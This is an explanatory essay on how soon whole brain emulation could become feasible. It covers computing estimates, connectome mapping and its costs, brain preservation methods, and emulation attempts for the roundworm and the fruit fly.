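# How soon could whole brain emulation become technically feasible?

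## What is whole brain emulation, and how much computing would it need?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run the model on a computer so that the same internal processes produce the same behavior as in the original. The idea appears in science fiction as "uploading". Nobody has yet done it for any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

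A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron collects input along its branches, and when its voltage crosses a threshold, it sends a spike down a long fibre to other cells. The junctions between cells are called synapses, and estimates of their number range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. A brain learns through changes in the strengths of its synapses, which occur with use.

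*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal cause and effect at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain behind it. If asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

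In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) express the same distinction in symbols. A brain's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and its output is g(x(t)). A program with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if similar starting states and the same inputs give the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. No program could meet this standard exactly for long, because tiny errors grow in a chaotic system and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest keeping the model's errors smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation only does things the original might have done. For an emulation to count as "whole", Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

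Whole brain emulation involves three tasks. The first is to map the brain's structure, including which neurons connect to which and through what kind of synapse. The second is to record activity in living brains, since a wiring map alone is not enough to determine how strongly or how fast each cell responds. The third is to build a model from both kinds of data and run it. Computing power matters mostly for the third task, and people have tried harder to estimate it than any other part of the problem.

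### The 2008 roadmap

Most of those numbers go back to Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their report grew out of a two-day workshop there in May 2007, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. Its central hypothesis is that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would need a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

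Sandberg and Bostrom rank the success criteria for brain emulation from lowest to highest. The first two are a parts list and a complete scan, which together make a database of the brain. Next is a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as the rhythms of deep sleep. After that comes a generic emulation, which has the full range of human behaviour and can learn. An individual emulation, the next level, resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. They also list consciousness and personal identity, but set both aside as too poorly understood to test.

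A separate scale, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop, has eleven levels of detail. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of high-level modules and level 11 goes down to quantum interactions. Three levels in the middle matter most:

- Level 4 is a network of spiking point neurons, each a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires.
- Level 5 uses compartment models, which divide each neuron into parts with their own voltages and ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane).
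- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals in each compartment.

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought a coarser model might do. Two others suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 or 9, where the model tracks protein complexes. This is weak evidence, since the report thanks only thirteen participants by name and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists. But nobody has settled the question since. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) describes newer modelling by Israeli and Dutch researchers in which single human neurons performed more complex computations than those of other mammals. This suggests that the simplest point neurons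 would not be detailed enough, though a few compartments per cell might still be enough.

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing speed needed for real-time emulation and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy it. In each pair of years below, the first is based on the price trend for commodity computers (ten times more power per dollar every 6.4 years) and the second on the trend for supercomputers (ten times more every 3.7 years). The last column shows the years for a $1 billion project, which they calculated by subtracting 19.1 and 11.1 years respectively.

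| Level | FLOP/s | $1 million machine | $1 billion machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking point neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 / 2019 | 2023 / 2008 |
| 5, compartment models | 10²² | 2068 / 2033 | 2049 / 2022 |
| 6, compartments with chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2087 / 2044 | 2068 / 2033 |

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate their estimates by simple multiplication, but their level 4 figure doesn't match its inputs. They assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which gives 10¹⁵ × 10 × 10³ = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten times the 10¹⁸ they print. On the trends they use, the difference adds roughly four to six years. Their level 5 arithmetic is correct, since 10¹⁵ compartments, 10³ operations each and 10⁴ steps a second give 10²² FLOP/s. With 10¹¹ neurons, that means 10,000 compartments per neuron, and the estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

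Some of these dates can now be checked. The supercomputer trend implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or one exaflop, in 2008. A footnote to the same table records that Roadrunner, a new machine at Los Alamos, had reached 1.7 petaflops that May, about a six-hundredth of the target. Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard benchmark in 2022. El Capitan followed in 2024 with 1.74 exaflops, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. The commodity trend's date of 2023 was therefore about right, while the supercomputer trend was some fourteen years too optimistic.

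The supercomputer column's forecast for level 5, 10²² FLOP/s by 2022, was also wrong. Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, has a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and only in low-precision arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that computers could run a full human emulation before mid-century if level 5 is enough. Without the supercomputer column, their figures barely support that conclusion, and only for a billion-dollar machine.

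### Newer estimates, and the shift from speed to memory

Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware needs "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. They use two scenarios to span the range of current practice. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are modeled as single points whose voltage rises with input, decays over time, and triggers a spike at a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and models the sodium and potassium channels in each, along with synapses that weaken and recover over short periods. Neither scenario includes the lasting synaptic changes behind long-term memory.

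The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026) uses the report's data to estimate that the richer scenario would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain. Neurons account for only 2% of this. The rest goes to 170 trillion synapses, each needing about 8 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second. The total is about 1/700 of the roadmap's figure for level 5, which also describes a compartment model, mainly because the post assumes five compartments per neuron instead of ten thousand. If human neurons need hundreds of compartments, the estimate should be higher.

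An event-driven program can also reduce the computing requirement by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that recalculates every synapse 10,000 times a second does nearly all its calculations on inactive synapses. djbinder estimates that event-driven updates and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the requirement to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even after allowing for long-term plasticity.

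At that point memory becomes the constraint. The state of every synapse must be kept in fast memory, whether or not the synapse is active, and djbinder estimates the total at about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take roughly 40,000 of them. Deleting the weakest synapses could reduce the number to 20,000 or even 10,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without them. At cloud prices, 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour. These calculations are rough and were made with a lot of help from an AI model, and the chip count depends on the assumption that five compartments are enough. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, also estimates 20,000 chips for a human brain, but for the simplest neurons and without the event-driven savings, so the agreement is partly coincidence.

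In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected enough storage to be available fairly soon and processing speed to be the harder problem. Processing speed has instead grown faster than memory and the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, against 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. From the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer of 2004, to El Capitan, processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory capacity 540-fold. This gap affects brain models more than most programs. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) explains that they do little arithmetic but fetch data constantly and in irregular patterns. One remedy is to put memory right beside the processors on a chip, as several AI accelerators already do.

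People discussing emulation often cite a much lower figure, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain, which is about the low-precision peak of a single H100. Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which could work in any way. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own mechanism, including whatever is wasteful in it. His estimate is therefore relevant to when computers could match human abilities, but has little bearing on when they could run a particular human brain.

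### The largest run so far

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The run, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), used 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) to simulate 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons joined by 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The run is commonly described as 1/120 of real time because of the second figure.

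The model built by Lu and colleagues was not an emulation. They based its wiring on MRI scans of one of the authors. They set the number of neurons in each small block of tissue by its volume of grey matter, and estimated the odds of a connection between blocks from a type of scan that shows the course of nerve fibres but not the direction in which they carry signals. They then used those odds to connect individual neurons at random. The average neuron had about 560 synapses, while real neurons have thousands. The team attributes the shortfall to limits on memory access and communication. The model also left out signal delays and learning.

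At rest, the model's simulated MRI signal correlated with the author's own at 0.93, but the team had tuned the synapses to produce that match. When they fed in signals from the visual area during a picture-rating task, the average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. They did the tuning on a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that much larger networks built from the same settings gave nearly the same MRI signal. If a model 430 times smaller fits about as well, we can't tell from the fit whether the individual neurons are right. The run does show that existing hardware can hold and update a network of this size, though slowly.

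Other teams are working at larger scales. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer, and Futurism has reported that a German team is preparing to simulate the 20 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex on JUPITER, one of the world's fastest machines. Neither project removes the basic difficulty, which is getting enough data about the brain. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, the main point of a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang is that fidelity depends on how much of a living brain scientists can measure, and not only on computing power.

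### Could any computer do it?

All these estimates rest on assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom spell out, and two matter most. The first, computability, is that a computer could in principle calculate everything the brain does, or that whatever it could not calculate makes no difference to behaviour. The second, scale separation, is that above some level of detail, a simple summary can stand in for the finer processes. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do from its logic without tracking the currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep disturbing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence at every level of detail. Scale separation is the less secure assumption, because no experiment has yet shown which level of detail would be enough for a brain.

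The best-known objections are to the assumption of computability. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of formal rules could prove, and that their understanding therefore cannot be a computation. The usual reply is that this argument only works if mathematicians reason consistently and can know that they do, and neither is obvious. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the physical basis of this understanding is quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes that stiffen cells.

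Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence that quantum effects play any such role. They cite calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark and others that quantum states in microtubules and ions would decay within 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, around ten orders of magnitude too fast to influence a spike. Hameroff and his allies answer that some mechanism may shield these states. Even such shielding would not rule out emulation, because ordinary quantum processes are computable. Simulating them on a conventional machine would take a prohibitive amount of computation, but a large enough quantum computer could run them. Only Penrose's stronger claim, that the brain uses physics no computer of any kind can reproduce, would make emulation impossible, and nobody has observed such physics.

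In *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for brain-machine interfaces, and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel raise a different objection. Besides firing spikes, neurons generate electromagnetic fields, which vary continuously and act back on the neurons. Nicolelis and Cicurel argue that no digital machine can capture this analogue part of the brain's activity.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already answered the general form of this argument. A digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity to any desired precision. Storing it with M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. Synapses are unreliable and brain tissue is electrically noisy, so beyond a modest number of bits, more bits would record only noise. Simulating the fields also looks feasible. Dividing the brain into 1.4 trillion small cells and tracking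 the field in each would take about 10 terabytes of memory, a small fraction of what the synapses need, although the processing would be comparable to that of a detailed compartment model.

An analogue brain would be impossible to emulate on any digital computer only if it used unlimited precision, which is unlikely in a warm, noisy organ made of atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if emulations kept failing for no other discernible reason, this would be some evidence for the sceptics. So far, every attempt has lacked data that an emulation would plainly need, so no failure has been unexplained.

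## How close is science to scanning a whole human brain?

Nobody has mapped every connection in a brain larger than a fruit fly's. Such a map, called a connectome, records all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the largest finished connectome, and mapping it at today's price per neuron would cost trillions of dollars.

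### The maps so far

| Map | Size | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm, 1986 | 302 neurons | finished |
| Female fruit fly, brain, 2024 | 139,255 neurons | finished |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 neurons | finished |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | about 140,000 neurons | imaged, corrections under way |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 neurons | about 1,700 neurons corrected |
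| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | about 16,000 cells | 104 cells corrected |

The worm map took 15 years to make by hand. One technician sliced and photographed the worms, and another laid plastic sheets over the prints and traced every neuron in coloured pen, according to the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021).

Software now does the first tracing and people correct it, a step called proofreading. Scientists and trained proofreaders began correcting the map of the female fly brain in 2019 through FlyWire, an online project that published it in *Nature* in October 2024. The male fly map followed in *Cell* in September 2026 and adds the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 years, or about half an hour per neuron.

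Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map of the male fly the largest brain map to date. It is less clear who first mapped a fly's whole central nervous system. AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) credits a Harvard and Princeton team in June, while Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* claims only the first finished map of a male.

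The zebrafish would be the first vertebrate on the list, but the map of its brain isn't finished. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, has imaged and traced the brain of a six-day-old fish, and annotators are partway through about 35 person-years of proofreading. Other labs can request drafts if they agree not to submit papers based on them before December 2027. Harvard and Google have also released a dataset from a second fish, with 187,053 cell bodies, and opened it to outside proofreaders.

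Researchers have mapped synapses in only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS Consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and found half a billion synapses. The human sample, a slab of similar volume that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, is less than a millionth of a brain. Its 150 million synapses come almost entirely from uncorrected software tracing, so it is much more useful for studying what human tissue looks like than for working out which cells connect to each other.

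### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue starts to decay within minutes of losing its blood supply. To prevent this, labs pump a chemical fixative through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it. Fixatives such as glutaraldehyde bind proteins together and hold the cells in place. The procedure would also kill a person.

A human brain would take years to scan, and a brain preserved before the technology exists would need to be stored for decades. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offered prizes for preserving a whole mammal brain well enough to trace its connections. 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company that studies the effects of cold on tissue, won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain.

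The winning method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, begins with glutaraldehyde. Over the next few hours, technicians replace much of the water in the tissue with antifreeze. The brain can then cool to about −135 °C and turn into a glass without forming ice crystals, which would tear the cells. The judges looked at electron microscope images of samples from each brain and found the fibres and synapses intact enough to trace, but they did not map either brain.

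One of the method's inventors later co-founded Nectome, a company that wants to offer it to people. Fixation has to begin around the moment of death, so Nectome planned to work with terminally ill patients under assisted-dying laws. In March 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that 25 people had paid refundable deposits of $10,000. The company had also preserved the brain of a woman who had died two and a half hours earlier, but the delay had damaged it. MIT then ended a research contract with Nectome, saying that nobody knows whether any method preserves all the molecules that matter to memory. Nectome has since developed a version intended for physician-assisted death and tested it on pigs. Nobody has mapped a human brain preserved this way.

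The prizes are good evidence that fixation can save the wiring of a large brain. They leave MIT's objection about molecules open.

### Slicing or expanding

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Tracing the fibres requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart.

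Electron microscopes don't have this problem. In the most common approach, technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices one by one. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams at once.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two points 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to separate them. LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) was the first method to use expansion to trace all the neurons in a block of brain tissue. The researchers stained all the protein in a piece of mouse cortex so that every cell showed up, expanded it about 16-fold and imaged it on a standard confocal microscope. They used tracing software from electron microscopy, and after proofreading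 the accuracy was similar to that of electron microscopy.

The figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | below 10 nm within a slice; depth set by slice thickness, often 30–100 nm | about 20 nm sideways and 50 nm in depth (LICONN) |
| Speed per machine | 100–200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime | about 17 million voxels a second (LICONN) |
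| Chemical information | very little | labels for chosen proteins, more than 20 in one specimen |
| Price per machine | $0.5–10 million | $175,000–250,000 for a fast light-sheet microscope |

LICONN is therefore roughly six to twelve times slower, on much cheaper equipment. The team's microscope limited its speed, and faster light microscopes exist, but so far only at coarser resolution. The stronger argument for expansion is that it provides chemical information a modeller would otherwise have to guess. LICONN's labels showed which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it. They also marked gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes usually miss.

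SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, aims to image an entire human brain. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute, at which a single beamline could cover a human brain in a little over two years. Its resolution is 300 nanometres, which is fine enough to locate cells and follow long fibre routes but much too coarse to show synapses.

### Tracing and proofreading

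Software makes two kinds of error when it follows neurons through the images. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins two different neurons. An axon (a neuron's output fibre) one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if each shows a slice 20 nanometres thick, so even if mistakes are very rare in any one image, the software is likely to break the axon somewhere.

Correcting these errors takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron, according to Schons, and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. Experts working on the human sample spent over 3.5 hours per cell. The human cells probably took less time than the mouse neurons only because the slab was 0.17 millimetres thick, so most long fibres were cut short.

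PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this work. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments, then uses a second neural network, trained on thousands of human-checked neurons, to reject results that aren't shaped like real neurons. On a volume of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the previous best method, and Google estimates that this speeds up proofreading as much as 84-fold. The speedup estimate comes from a single, unusually clean dataset. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) still call proofreading the step that limits the whole field. They assembled 716,485 expert corrections from fly, fish, mouse and human tissue to train further AI proofreaders, so the software should improve on messier data too.

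E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins. Each neuron makes its own random combination of these proteins, which fills the whole cell and acts as a barcode. Antibody stains reveal the barcode wherever the cell appears, so software can match two fragments even across a missing slice. Earlier methods gave neurons a few hundred distinguishable colours at most, and E11 Bio estimates that its barcodes are more than 750 times as diverse.

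A human brain would need more codes still, though fewer than one per cell. Using 25 markers, each present or absent, gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, codes. With 80 billion neurons, thousands would share each code, but this causes confusion only when two neurons with the same code touch. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would share a code with a cell they connect to, and that their positions would usually be enough to tell them apart.

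Delivery is a bigger problem, because the better viruses that travel through the blood reach only 5 to 20% of brain cells, and mapping a connectome requires reaching nearly all of them. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcoding can't help with a brain already in storage. A human volunteer would need gene therapy across the whole brain before death.

### What a mouse brain would cost

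A mouse has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres of brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping all of it would take up to 17 years. Schons reports that the estimate put the cost of imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and the cost of proofreading at $7–21 billion.

| | Imaging | Proofreading | Total |
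| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wellcome's estimate, 2023 | $200–300 million | $7–21 billion | $7.2–21.3 billion |
| Proofreading cut 80-fold | $200–300 million | $88–263 million | $288–563 million |
| Imaging also cut 10-fold | $20–30 million | $88–263 million | $108–293 million |

The second row differs from the first only in applying PATHFINDER's improvement. Proofreading, which made up over 95% of the budget in the first row, now costs about as much as imaging. This agrees with another figure in Schons's essay, that PATHFINDER gets through 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at the outsourced rate of $10 an hour.

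However, Wellcome's starting figure may be too low. It implies $100–300 per neuron, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the direct cost of proofreading a difficult mouse neuron at about $400. If every neuron were that hard, proofreading would still cost $350 million after the 80-fold cut.

The third row gives a projection by E11 Bio (2024) that expansion and light-sheet microscopes can match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. The projection is for E11 Bio's own technology, and nobody has tested it on a whole brain.

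Schons's headline estimate is $100 million and about five years. The cost is slightly below the low end of the third row, so nearly everything would have to go right. Later in the essay, he expects a first mouse connectome to cost "low hundreds of millions", which fits the arithmetic better.

Other timetables are slower. The US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that researchers expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. That means 2036 to 2041, counting from now, which is close to when Wellcome's 17 years would end.

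Much of the disagreement is about money and whether the methods can be integrated. Schons describes what a well-funded project could do if expansion, barcodes and automated tracing worked together on a whole brain. LICONN's test volume was 500,000 times smaller than a mouse brain, and scaling up that much rarely goes smoothly. The mid-2030s look achievable if a funder commits several hundred million dollars soon; otherwise, the McGovern range is the safer guess.

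### From mouse to human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent fish and fly projects, a 165-fold drop in almost 40 years. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall another 10,000-fold, to about $0.01. At the historical rate, that would take close to 70 years.

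The cost per neuron has fallen faster recently. The mouse budget with PATHFINDER comes to $4–8 per neuron, even though mouse neurons are much harder to trace than fly neurons. A $1 billion human map would still require a further 400- to 800-fold cut in that cost. Schons multiplies his own mouse estimate by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

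Storage looks manageable if the images are compressed. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a scan of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of storage capacity in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, a few times what a very large data centre holds.

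Proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic. At PATHFINDER's current speed, proofreading a human brain would still take about 18 billion hours, or a year's work for nine million people. Proofreading software has improved so quickly that this may not remain an obstacle for long.

Imaging is harder to speed up, because somebody has to build the microscopes and handle the tissue. The LessWrong post that put an emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 chips also estimates the scanning effort in microscope-years, the work one machine does in a year of continuous running. Its figures are rough:

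- **Electron microscopy:** about 190,000 microscope-years, at a cost on the order of $100 billion.
- **LICONN as it stands:** about 900,000 microscope-years.
- **LICONN's preparation with much faster light-sheet microscopes:** about 16,000 microscope-years, at a cost of perhaps $4 billion.

The first figure scales up a mouse scan by 20 electron microscopes over four years. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution, although the post describes the scan as something that happened. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated how long such a scan would take. Their calculation is still a reasonable basis for scaling, and Wellcome's report gives a similar estimate for humans, about 30,000 electron microscopes for a decade. But the $100 billion figure looks low, because multiplying Wellcome's imaging budget for the mouse by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion.

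The $4 billion estimate is the most encouraging and the least certain. It is roughly the price of 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each, and leaves out tissue preparation, storage and proofreading. It also assumes that the fast microscopes can work at LICONN's resolution of 20 nanometres. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a new lens for them that should reach 50 to 150 nanometres in expanded tissue. If the chemical labels needed several rounds of staining and imaging, the number of microscope-years would rise in proportion. Finishing in one year would require running all 16,000 microscopes at once, but manufacturers currently make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year.

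## Can a wiring map be turned into a working brain?

Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has turned it into a convincing emulation. Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly, where a very simple model based on the wiring map has correctly predicted how some of its circuits behave. It is unclear how far either result applies to mammals, whose brains are much larger and depend more on learning.

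### The worm

OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, models the worm from the ion channels in its cells to its muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it doesn't seek food, respond to temperature or learn. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sends signals to the body but receives none from the senses. Researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm infers the rest from other species.

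BAAIWorm, released in 2024, closes that loop. Its simulated worm senses a chemical in the water and zigzags towards it, much as a real one does. The model includes 14 types of ion channel and divides neurons into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, but it covers only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The team checked five of these against recordings from real cells and extrapolated to the others. Nobody has measured the strengths of the synapses, so the team used an optimiser to find values that reproduced the activity patterns of live worms. Many different sets of strengths might do that equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model works the way the worm does.

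Both models also leave out neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells that share no synapse with the sender. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring map didn't predict, because neurons also communicate outside synapses.

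Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. While it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in immobilised worms and less than a third in moving ones. They are also short. One large dataset has 16 minutes of recording per worm, at fewer than two images a second.

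In another project, researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend they measured continued, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

So attempts to emulate the worm have failed largely because researchers haven't collected the necessary data, and this doesn't show that emulation is impossible. But even according to the reply, the wiring map wasn't enough. Davy Deng, an MIT researcher who works on worm emulation, draws the same conclusion in the McGovern Institute feature. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

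### The fly

The best test of what wiring can do is *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Berkeley. The model has 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all with identical properties, connected according to the map of the female fly's brain. The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of cells. Software predicted which neurotransmitter each cell releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the cells it connects to.

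Each neuron has a voltage v and a total input g, which change as follows:

- dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms
- dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron spikes, g in each downstream cell jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The jump is upward for excitatory synapses and downward for inhibitory ones. A cell rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. With these values, one spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses must act together to make a resting cell fire.

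The only free parameter is the figure of 0.275, which the team chose so that activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum rate. The other values came from earlier studies.

The team then activated chosen sensory neurons in the model and compared the results with real flies. Activating the sugar sensors at the same rate activated MN9 in every run, but did so in only 1 of 100 models with randomly shuffled connection strengths. The response therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring. Biologists had linked another group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, to an attraction to low salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Live flies reacted the same way when the team switched the neurons on with light.

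When the team activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae in the model, it identified members of every cell group that biologists had already placed in the grooming circuit. The model also predicted that one set of sensory neurons would not strongly excite a particular neuron, despite having 78 synapses onto it. Imaging in live flies confirmed this.

The model's predictions agreed with experiment in 91% of 164 cases, but that figure overstates its predictive ability. Of these predictions, 106 came from a screen in which the team activated one cell type at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. Only 14 types moved it, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%, compared with the model's 95%. More impressively, the model identified 10 of those 14 types and wrongly flagged only one other. It was right on 84% of the predictions outside the screen.

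Shiu and colleagues' model leaves out gap junctions, long-range neuropeptides, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. Every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron at rest has no effect. This probably explains why the model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model also failed on Usnea, a cell type that appears to depend on neuropeptides. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, so these tests cover short, well-studied paths from sensor to muscle while the rest of the brain stays inactive.

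Another team filled in some of the missing values by training a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, adjusting the properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion. The simulated cells then responded much like the real ones. This method works when researchers know what a circuit is for, which they don't yet know for most of the brain.

### Flies with bodies

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced on 8 March that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected the Berkeley model to a simulated body. He said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches Shiu's score for predictions about circuits, which doesn't measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

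Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a combination of published brain and body models. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off dust, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program updates the brain model with input from the senses, then uses the brain model's output to update the body.

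A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon uses only a few, including two for steering and one for forward speed. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking movements. Visual signals reach the brain model but have little effect on what the fly does. The model also largely lacks plasticity. Eon cautions against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce the full range of fly behaviour.

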